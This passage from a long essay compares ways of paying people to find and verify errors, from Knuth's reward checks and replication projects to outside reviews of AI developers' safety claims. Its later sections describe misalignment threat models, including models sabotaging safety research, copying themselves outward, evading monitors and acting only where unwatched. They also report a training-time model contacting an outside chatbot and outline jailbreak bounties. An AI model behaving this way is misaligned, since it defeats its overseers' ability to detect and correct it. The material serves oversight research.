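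The planned journal would give reviewers a publication to list when they apply for jobs. That might attract junior researchers who care more about their careers than about 1,000 francs. But it would not protect them from offended authors, and it could make their criticism easier to find.

On their project page, the organizers describe the automation and "democratization" of error detection as the main strategy for sustaining such work in the long run. AI tools have improved a lot since ERROR began and could already do much of a reviewer's search for miscopied numbers and faulty code, but ERROR would still need recommenders for cases like Hehman's.

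## Other ways of paying checkers: standing rewards, authorship, salaries and legal awards

ERROR and Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist, both pay cash to people who find errors. ERROR has too few reviewers, while Knuth, who has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years, now receives so many that he has stopped reading new ones. Other schemes pay with authorship, a salary or a share of a legal settlement. Some of these schemes lack people to find errors, and others lack people to confirm them.

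### Knuth's reward checks

Knuth is best known for *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multivolume work on algorithms that he has been writing since the 1960s. He pays $2.56 to the first person who reports each error. The amount is a programmer's joke, since 256 is written as 100 in hexadecimal (base 16), making 256 cents one "hexadecimal dollar". Hardly anyone reports errors for the money, and many winners have framed the check instead of cashing it.

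Knuth himself decides whether an error is real, because he wants to take personal responsibility for his books and insists on verifying everything carefully (Knuth, 2026, *Moratorium*). Language models have made his readers so productive that reports arrive faster than he can read them. If a report on a book is submitted after November 25, 2026, he won't look at it until he has posted an updated list of that book's known errors. When he announced this policy, he was not yet accepting new reports on any book.

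Knuth sampled recent reports at random and found that the vast majority repeated errors that other readers had already sent in. He doesn't complain that the reports are wrong. Repeats are unsurprising if many readers run the same pages through the same few models. Paying only the first finder limits Knuth's spending, but he still has to check every report. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 900 of them are repeats, and each takes ten minutes to read and compare with the others. He would owe $256 for the other 100 and need about 167 hours to check them all. An up-to-date list of known errors would let readers discard most repeats themselves.

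Knuth reports on his *Recent News* page (2026) that a reader, Soojin Nam, used Claude to find a serious bug in a program that Knuth had put online in the early 2000s.

On the same page, Knuth says that he tried to improve on the published literature in many of his newer exercises, and that nobody has reported a mistake in several of the most notable ones. He had hundreds of chances to make one, so he suspects that nobody has checked the details. He asks readers to write to him if they have read one of these exercises and its answer very carefully and believe that everything is correct. A reward for errors can't get him this information, because a reader who finds no mistakes has no reason to write. ERROR avoids this problem by paying its reviewers a fee whatever they find.

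Two software bounty programs stopped paying for related reasons. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) reports that the file-transfer tool curl ended its payouts in January 2026 to reduce the large number of bad reports it was receiving, many of them AI-generated. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, paused new submissions because people using AI were finding bugs faster than volunteers could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*.

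### How many AI-reported errors are real

*AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (Nature, 2025) describes two projects that began running language models over large numbers of published papers in late 2024. Volunteers in the Black Spatula Project had checked about 500 papers by the time of the article and were contacting the authors privately. The project is named after a study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen utensils, which gave 60 times 7,000 as 42,000 instead of 420,000 and so put the safe daily dose ten times too low. YesNoError, which raised its money through a cryptocurrency, had analysed 37,000 papers in two months and posted the results on its website, often before anyone had looked at them.

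Estimates of how many flags were correct differed widely. YesNoError asked authors about roughly 100 mathematical errors from an early batch. About 90% of them replied, and all but one agreed that the error was real. But Nick Brown, who investigates research integrity, looked at 40 papers flagged on the site and found false alarms in 14 (35%). In some cases the model had flagged a figure as missing when it was there. He thought most of the remaining problems were matters of writing.

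Both results may be right. An author can confirm a mathematical error in minutes and can hardly dispute it, whereas Brown looked at flags of every kind. The 83.2% that experts upheld in *To Err Is Human* falls between the two.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a tool catches 80% of flawed calculations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 calculations are flawed, it raises 80 correct flags and 45 false ones, so 64% of its flags are correct. If only ten are flawed, it raises eight correct flags and about 50 false ones, so only 14% are correct. The tool is equally good in both cases, but checking its flags is far more tedious in the second.

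This may help to explain what happened at curl, whose code many people have searched for flaws. In May 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a scan by one of Anthropic's newest models that listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Tsai notes that after several hours of work, the curl team had confirmed one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg also knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, so curl would lose a lot by refusing all AI-assisted reports.

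### Authorship: the Institute for Replication

The economist Abel Brodeur founded the Institute for Replication in 2022. It holds one-day events called Replication Games, where small teams of researchers each take a recent paper from their own field, run its code and look for problems. Despite the name, most of the work is reproductions and robustness checks. Participants become co-authors on a large paper that combines the teams' results, but they receive no bounty.

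*Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first 110 papers, all from leading economics and political science journals. The teams could fully reproduce the published numbers of more than 85% of them. But they found coding errors in about 25% of all the papers, not counting trivial problems such as a missing software package. Reinhart and Rogoff's published number was also reproducible, although their spreadsheet had a faulty formula.

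The teams also ran 5,511 re-analyses, of which about 70% supported the original result. The re-analyses gave a smaller effect than the original 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. If the original authors had picked whichever analysis gave the largest effect, that figure would have been higher. However, statistical significance fell to an average of 77% of its original level.

About 27 of the 110 papers, or a quarter, had coding errors. ERROR has found one major error in four reviews, but the two rates aren't comparable, because many coding errors leave a paper's conclusions intact. The difference in output is easier to interpret. The Institute got through 110 papers in about two years without paying the checkers. Its checkers work together for a day, whereas an ERROR reviewer works alone for about a week. The Institute also chooses papers whose data and code are already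 public, so it can start without an author's consent.

At the Institute, a team writes up what it found, the original authors can respond, and readers see both. Nobody has the role of ERROR's recommender, so a dispute over the right statistical model can stay open indefinitely. Participants become co-authors whether or not they find an error, so they have less reason to exaggerate than someone paid a bonus for finding one. However, a team that overturns a famous result may also get a separate publication.

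The Institute has used the same format to test AI. For *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work with as little guidance as possible. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, but the AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points lower than the human-only teams'. Human-only teams also found more major errors, averaging 0.7 more per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

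Those results are out of date, because the teams used the ChatGPT of 2024 and AI systems have since become far better at running and correcting code on their own. But people with an AI assistant found fewer serious errors than people without one, and that result may still matter. If the cause was that they trusted its answers too readily, or spent the day writing prompts instead of reading code, a better model would not necessarily fix this. Repeating the experiment with current systems would show whether the problem remains.

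### Salaries: the Medical Evidence Project

Reading a clinical trial closely enough to detect invented data can take weeks and may turn up nothing. A salary pays for that time. The Medical Evidence Project, which began in 2025, pays investigators from a $900,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its leader, James Heathers, specializes in detecting impossible or suspicious statistics. The project belongs to the Center for Scientific Integrity, the nonprofit that runs the website Retraction Watch.

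Its investigators look for bad studies that could be harming patients through the guidelines doctors follow. In an earlier case, European guidelines recommended starting some patients on beta-blockers before surgery, partly because of a family of Dutch trials that an inquiry later discredited. Bouri, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2014) left those trials out of their *Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade* and pooled the remaining nine. They found that starting patients on the drugs raised their risk of death within 30 days by 27%.

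Paying per error would send people to the papers that are easiest to fault. A salaried team can start with a treatment and check the trials that support it. It can also report that a trial looks sound, which Knuth has to beg his readers to do. A wage paid from a grant also reduces the career risk that junior reviewers face at ERROR.

The $900,000 would pay for about 310 reviews at ERROR's planned cost of roughly $2,900 each, if ERROR could find the reviewers. A funder who pays salaries needs to find only a few very good people, but has to judge them well, because they are paid even if they choose poor targets. The investigators have no more formal power than ERROR's recommenders. They can publish their evidence, but journals decide whether to retract a trial and medical societies decide whether to change a guideline.

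### A legal award: Dana-Farber

Sholto David, a biologist in Wales, looks for duplicated and altered images in scientific papers. In January 2024 he wrote on the blog *For Better Science* about papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston that seemed to use the same image for different experiments. Within weeks, the institute said it was seeking to retract six papers and correct 31.

In April 2024 David sued under the False Claims Act. This US law lets a private person sue, on the government's behalf, anyone who has obtained federal money through false statements. The government can recover up to three times its loss, plus penalties. The person who sued gets 15% to 25% of the recovery if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

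In December 2025, Dana-Farber agreed to pay $15 million in a Justice Department case over National Institutes of Health grants and 14 papers containing misrepresented or duplicated images and data. David's share was 17.5%, or $2,625,000, about 900 times ERROR's largest bonus. The law would have allowed him between $2.25 million and $3.75 million in a case that the government takes over.

Liability under the False Claims Act depends on whether an institution knowingly made false statements that mattered to the government's decision to pay, whereas a referee in a scientific dispute would ask whether each image is wrong and whether the paper's conclusion survives without it. Government investigators can demand laboratory records and question witnesses, which no journal editor or ERROR reviewer can do. They then negotiate with the institution. Dana-Farber could have contested the claims in court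 but chose to settle, so no judge or jury ruled on them. The $15 million reflects the size of the grants, the strength of the evidence and what each side expected to happen at trial, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 14 papers reached a false conclusion.

This route covers only errors that involve federal money and a deliberate or reckless falsehood, so honest mistakes such as Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet slip don't count. The law also restricts suits based on information that is already public, unless the person suing is its original source. Generally, only the first person to file can claim an award, just as Knuth paid only the first person to report each error.

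The law also requires a suit to stay under seal for at least 60 days, and courts often extend this secrecy for years while the government investigates. David had already published his evidence, but if someone files first and stays silent, other scientists keep relying on the suspect papers in the meantime.

The awards can be much larger. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million over claims that a laboratory had used falsified data to win grants, and the former employee who sued, Joseph Thomas, received $33.75 million, or 30%. Thomas had inside knowledge of the events, while David worked only from published papers, so the law can pay both insiders and outsiders. But nobody can rely on these awards for a living. Most people who search for manipulated images do so unpaid, and very few will ever receive an award.

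### Paying mathematicians to read AI's proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its internal models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company put them in a public repository with procedures for revising and citing them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

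A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised 14 others. In one of the three, the model had used +1 where the paper's conventions called for −1. With the correct sign, a count that had to be zero was not zero, so a theorem the proof depended on did not apply. The other two used the same construction, so they failed too.

On October 15 the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with such results. OpenAI pledged $5 million. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic pledged the same amount, including computing power and access to Claude. That leaves about $5 million for the foundation to contribute.

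The foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). Researchers who receive grants can also use the two companies' models and computers. The announced terms include no fee per manuscript or bonus for finding a mistake, so this is a grant program rather than a bounty. OpenAI promised to share details of the workshops later but gave no date.

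OpenAI's $5 million comes to $6,925 for each of the 722 manuscripts, more than twice ERROR's budget for a review. On Mathstodon, a social network popular with mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) estimated that this would pay for perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time. The 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals form 372 families of related results, so a group that mastered one manuscript might be able to check several. The money comes to about $13,400 per family. But much of it will pay for travel and meetings, and a week may not be enough to check a long proof. Justin Solomon, an associate dean of engineering at MIT, said on a podcast that he gave up in the opening pages of an earlier OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow.

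Many mathematicians were already angry. *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that two of them had said they were close to a similar result on fluid flow and had asked whether OpenAI built on their work, which the company denied. The day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called it a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the association said, as quoted in *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (Euronews, 2026). The association made its statement eight days before the offer of money, so it was not judging the offer's terms.

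Computers can do some of the checking. About 42% of the main results came with material in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A complete Lean proof could not have contained the faulty sign. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suggested that OpenAI first release the manuscripts that Lean had verified and then ask for help with the others. Human checkers would then not spend time on steps a computer had already confirmed.

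Where no formal proof exists, experts have to decide whether an answer is right, and they make mistakes too. 凤凰网 describes a physics test of 50 research-level problems on which graders marked some of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. Experts rechecked and found that some of the reference answers were wrong. After the corrections, the model had 49 right.

A proof may also be correct without anyone understanding it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) is a set of recommendations from AGMAI, an advisory group of nine mathematicians and physicists, informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It starts from the norm that a paper's authors should understand the argument, verify it and take responsibility for it. A person who prompts a model may be unable to do any of these. AGMAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't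 use, and to help pay for the work of understanding the results.

According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI had approached some of the group's members about an external advisory board, and they formed an independent group instead. Members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. They advise on how to release results but do not rule on individual proofs.

Before its next release, on October 26, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to understand three new sets of results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company is candid about how much work remains for others, and most of that work falls to people it doesn't employ.

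### Finders or checkers

| Scheme | What the worker receives | Who decides | What ran short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knuth's books | $2.56 for each new error | Knuth | Knuth's time |
| Institute for Replication | Co-authorship | Nobody; both sides publish | Agreement on disputed analyses |
| Medical Evidence Project | A salary | Journals and medical societies | Paid time for long investigations |
| Dana-Farber case | 17.5% of the settlement | Government lawyers and the institute, by negotiation | Power to obtain records and impose a penalty |
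| AI-written mathematics | Grants for workshops and similar work | Lean for some proofs, experts for the rest | Expert readers |

Knuth and the mathematicians lack checkers because AI has made it easy to produce error reports and proofs in bulk. Raising Knuth's reward to $100 would bring him more reports but no more time to check them. ERROR differs because its reviewers both search for errors and gather the evidence for them.

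The Dana-Farber case doesn't fit either description. David found the images without any promise of payment, and Dana-Farber began correcting papers before he sued. The lawsuit added access to private records and a financial penalty, which more finders or scientific referees would not have provided.

Funders can relieve a shortage of checkers by paying people to read and judge, as the Simons Foundation's partners propose. But that works only if someone will accept their judgment. Knuth insists on verifying every correction himself, so a larger budget would not clear his backlog.

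## How outsiders review AI safety claims now

AI developers already let some outsiders judge their safety claims, but they generally choose the reviewers and control what those reviewers see. Since October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has published at least five reviews of risk assessments by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. This is an unusually long public record for such a relationship.

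### What Anthropic argued in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had by July 15, including one that only its own staff could use. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For example, such a model might use its access to a company's systems to tamper with safety research or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous assessment.

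The first of the argument's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. Several later claims depend on this one. Anthropic reasons that severe misalignment would have left signs, and says it has seen none. The absence of signs is good evidence only if a misaligned model could not have hidden them.

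In the monitoring step, Anthropic expects that a model trying to cause harm would make many attempts, many of them where monitors are watching, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. If a model makes ten attempts and monitoring has an independent one-in-five chance of catching each, Anthropic has an 89% chance of catching at least one. Repeated attempts help the defender here, whereas they helped the attacker in the invented water-supply case. The 89% figure does not hold if the model can tell where nobody is watching and acts only there.

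Anthropic acknowledges this kind of weakness. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognize tests more often, than it believes. The report also includes Claude's short review of the risk assessment.

### METR's review in October

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

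The two judgments are compatible because they rest on different evidence. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The first reason gets weaker as new models become more capable. METR was also not confident that the assessment methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. So Anthropic may have been right about its July models without having a sound way to tell when a later model becomes dangerous.

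The reviewers, who describe their review as "relatively lightweight", worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report. That version contained examples Anthropic had removed before publication. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is at least a partial defeater, and people who had only the public report could not have found it, even if they were highly skilled and well paid.

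Anthropic had engaged METR for the review and could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither. It sent comments before publication, and METR made minor changes in response but did not change its conclusions. This counts somewhat in METR's favor, since the published verdict was not flattering. A veto could still do harm, because the public might never learn that a company had blocked a harsher review, and reviewers who know about the veto may soften their wording in advance.

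### A sound conclusion from a weak argument

METR (2026) had similarly found in May that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not establish a different claim. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, automating research and development.

One of METR's objections concerned an error as simple as Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet slip. When Anthropic summarized its survey of people's use of the model, it counted one missing response as a "no". Anyone with the survey data could confirm the error.

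The other objections required more judgment. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk even when the responses were counted correctly, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions had framing problems. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Another objection was that Anthropic had looked for full automation of AI research, although a model that greatly speeds up the research without fully automating it could be dangerous sooner.

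METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because of information that had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

A bounty that paid only for overturned conclusions would have paid nothing for any of this. ERROR's larger bonuses work much like that, which is reasonable for scientific papers. But in a safety case the developer has the burden of proof, so an argument that doesn't persuade its readers has failed even if the system is harmless.

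Anthropic responded to the criticism. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The two organizations had followed a similar process in March for a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated February 11, then reviewed the revised version it received on March 3. They disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic's tests for misalignment could detect a problem. In ERROR's terms, METR was the reviewer and Anthropic was the author, but there was no recommender to rule on the points where they still disagreed.

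### More access, more redactions

METR's access has varied a lot. For METR's first review, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. The October 2026 reviewers had a single document.

On October 15, 2026, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings.

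Anthropic can still redact confidential information, though, as it did in November. METR had used extensive private data to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

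The veto in October led to no redactions, but redactions removed most of the best evidence from the more independent review in November. This is probably because reviewers who see more secrets have more to leave out. The loss matters most to readers when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed already. A market on whether they had crossed it would be hard to settle because the data are private and experts who have seen them are unsure what they mean. The bet would also have to specify which version of the threshold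 counts, because Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous Risk Report.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks it is too early to speak of verifying such claims. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could form their own views and judge how good the evaluators are.

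She is right that "the risk is low" is a poor target for a bounty, but the May review suggests that she overstates the point a little. An argument for an imprecise conclusion can still contain precise steps, such as the count of survey responses in which METR found an error.

### Who pays the reviewers

METR is funded by donations. As of 2025, it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free access to models and computing credits. This fits the standard in Anthropic's October announcement that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially.

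Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits less well. Anthropic pays Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work, whereas ERROR's budget is about $290,000. Anthropic also notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

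Independence involves more than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

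I think the point about authority is the strongest of these, but METR's reviews are still useful to readers who want to know where Anthropic's argument is weak. The social ties are harder to weigh. They have not stopped METR from repeatedly publishing criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, but METR has also agreed with Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic risk in the reviews from May, October and November. One would expect that agreement if Anthropic was right, but also if METR was a friendly reviewer.

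### OpenAI's staged reviews

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback). Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

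In November, OpenAI explained its current procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model starts in isolated research, then goes to employees for ordinary work, and finally to the public. Before each move, the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review.

The people who oversee these reviews are mostly insiders. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject.

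Outsiders review AI safety claims by invitation. OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models before public release. In November, it also named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These give invited assessors some way to contest what the company says. An uninvited critic has no comparable position and would have to start from what OpenAI publishes, such as the system cards that summarize its test results.

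OpenAI says that one of its safety measures, a central control system, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An outsider with access could easily check this with a stopwatch, but the test would leave open the important question of whether a person or system would give the order when it was needed.

On September 20, 2026, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The 35 seconds hardly matters compared with that delay. OpenAI's systems now stop a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which is a good answer to this objection. The argument then depends mainly on whether monitoring will detect the behavior, and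 measuring response times can't test that.

### Bounties for defeating safeguards

Developers run bounties for problems such as jailbreaks, but not for errors in their safety arguments. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5, meaning a single method that got the model to answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers using several methods could earn $10,000. Researchers had to apply or be invited, and had to keep their findings confidential.

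That same year, Anthropic used the bug bounty platform HackerOne to offer selected researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, it had also let the public attack a demonstration of its safeguards for about a week. Four people got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

These bounties are much easier to judge than ERROR's, because the question is whether the model gave answers it should have refused. The developer still decides, and borderline answers can need an expert, but a winner can point to a transcript. The top prizes are also about nine times what ERROR's organizers planned to spend on an average review.

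A successful attack proves that the product failed, but whether it refutes a written safety claim depends on the wording. If the developer of the water-supply model had claimed that nobody could get past its safeguards, one success would refute the claim. If it had claimed only that an attack would take an expert many hours and that staff would probably notice, the same success might be consistent with the claim. If it had claimed that the model lacks the knowledge to help, someone would have to check whether the model's answers are useful before treating the success as evidence against the claim.

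The more important problem here is that a jailbreak bounty would pay nothing to the outsider who found 30 crashed runs in the developer's test logs, or to METR for its criticism of Anthropic's survey. An unclaimed prize is also weak evidence of safety unless the developer says how many people tried, and for how long. Neither these bounties nor the reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI offer a set payment for finding a flaw in a written safety argument, and none of them uses a market.

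### Reporting flaws without an invitation

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and a large group of colleagues proposed a way for uninvited outsiders to report flaws in AI systems. They wanted a standard report form and rules for what testers may do. They asked developers to accept reports on many kinds of flaws, not just ordinary security holes, and to promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Because a flaw in one company's model often affects other companies' models, they also proposed a shared center to pass reports on to everyone concerned.

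Testers who fear a lawsuit or a closed account may keep quiet whatever the reward, and legal protection would help with that. A standard form might also make it easier to spot duplicate reports like the ones that overwhelmed Knuth.

OpenAI has since opened part of this process to its own staff. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. But the policy covers things that have already gone wrong, and Longpre and colleagues also focused mainly on how AI systems behave. Someone who wants to challenge a calculation in a safety case has no faulty output to attach to the form and may not have permission to see the calculation.

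## Who could decide that a reported flaw is real

When METR criticizes Anthropic's safety arguments and Anthropic disagrees, readers can compare both sides' written arguments, but nobody has the authority to decide who is right. In a scheme that pays people for finding flaws, someone has to decide whether each reported flaw is real before paying for it.

### Five ways to reach a verdict

| Scheme | Who rules | Standard | Time taken | Appeal |
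|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERROR | A recommender acting for ERROR | Is there an error, and does it affect a core conclusion? | About three months for the first review, apparently about a year for another | None, though authors can publish a reply |
| Replication market | Nobody; a replication result settles the bet under a rule written beforehand | Usually an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05 | Usually months; about two years for SCORE's first forecasts | None for traders |
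| Knuth's books | Knuth | His own verification | No deadline | None |
| False Claims Act case | A judge or jury, unless the parties settle | Did someone knowingly make a false statement that mattered to the government's decision to pay? | 20 months from lawsuit to settlement for Dana-Farber | A higher court, unless the parties settle |
| Outside review of an AI safety claim | Nobody; METR and the developer each publish their view | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | About one to three months | None, but the developer can revise its report and METR its review |

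Of these, only the legal route can force anyone to hand over evidence, and only a court's ruling can be appealed to a higher authority. One of ERROR's organizers would like error checking to become a separate institution. In the comments on *The ERROR project*, he cited the US drug regulator as an example of what such a body can achieve, since it kept thalidomide off the American market while pregnant women in Germany were taking it. That regulator can refuse to approve a drug, whereas ERROR's recommenders and METR's reviewers can only publish their opinions.

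Reaching a verdict may take much less time than getting the evidence into a usable state. *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* concerns a highly cited psychology paper. About a year before the ruling, nobody could reproduce the paper's results from its code. The reviewer repaired the code and reproduced the main results. The remaining issues were a typo, some rounding and reporting problems, and differences in how to calculate effect sizes, so the recommender easily judged the errors minor.

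A second ruling shows how a referee can handle a dispute over method. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel had used machine learning to test whether people's traits predict whom they will desire. According to *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, the reviewer, Florian Pargent, found small slips, such as 38 predictors where there should have been 40. He also objected that the paper's method of estimating its models' accuracy tends to overstate it. The recommender thought this objection might have changed readers' conclusions if the paper had reported no other estimates. But the team had also tested the models on a separate sample, and the conclusions held there, so the recommender could rule without deciding exactly how far off the first estimates were.

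METR has no recommender to decide whether a reported flaw is real. It reviewed both the original and the expected revision of Anthropic's February report, which let Anthropic fix flaws and get credit for doing so, but this approach doesn't help when the developer thinks there is no flaw.

### Experts can disagree without anyone being wrong

A referee's job would be easier if competent people always reached the same answer from the same data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026), SCORE's robustness study, tested whether they do. For each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts received the same claim, along with the paper and its data. The 457 analysts each used whatever method they thought best. SCORE's researchers had already removed papers whose results they had tried and failed to reproduce,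 so spreadsheet errors probably explain little of any differences between the analysts' answers.

Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original on a scale called Cohen's d. (For two groups, d is the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within a group.) For a study with the median original effect, 0.43, that meant an estimate between 0.38 and 0.48. 57% of the estimates were within 0.20 of the original. But 74% of the 504 re-analyses reached the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive and 2% found the opposite.

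Lack of skill doesn't seem to be the reason. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results, though most rated themselves highly. Other researchers graded a subset of the analyses, and the original conclusions held up somewhat more often in analyses graded medium than in analyses graded high.

The study can't show that every difference was legitimate. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that some re-analyses may have been weak, and that some analysts may have wanted to say something new. Others may have stayed close to the original analysis because they had read it. The new effects were also smaller on the whole, with a median of 0.35, so perhaps some original authors had favored analyses that gave large effects.

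For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion, and for 80, a majority did. If each analyst had had the same 74% chance of agreeing with every claim, then with five analysts per claim, about 22 claims would have had unanimous support and about 89 a majority. The actual results varied more from claim to claim, which suggests that some claims leave much more room for disagreement than others. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments had unanimous support, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational data. Researchers usually have more choices to make with observational data, and someone writing a safety case also has a great many.

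If a bounty paid for any reasonable analysis that failed to support a paper's conclusion, somebody could have collected on 66 of these 100 papers after about five attempts at each. A referee therefore also has to ask for a reason to think that the original analysis was wrong. ERROR's ruling on Hehman's paper met that standard, because the paper's method did not fully account for population.

### The choice of test changes the answer

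Even a rule that needs no referee depends on someone's judgment about which test to use. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) compared SCORE's results for reproduction, robustness and replication. The correlations between the three were only 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, which suggests that they measure different things. The correlation between reproduction and robustness is probably unreliable, because a claim's chance of getting a robustness check depended partly on whether it had reproduced.

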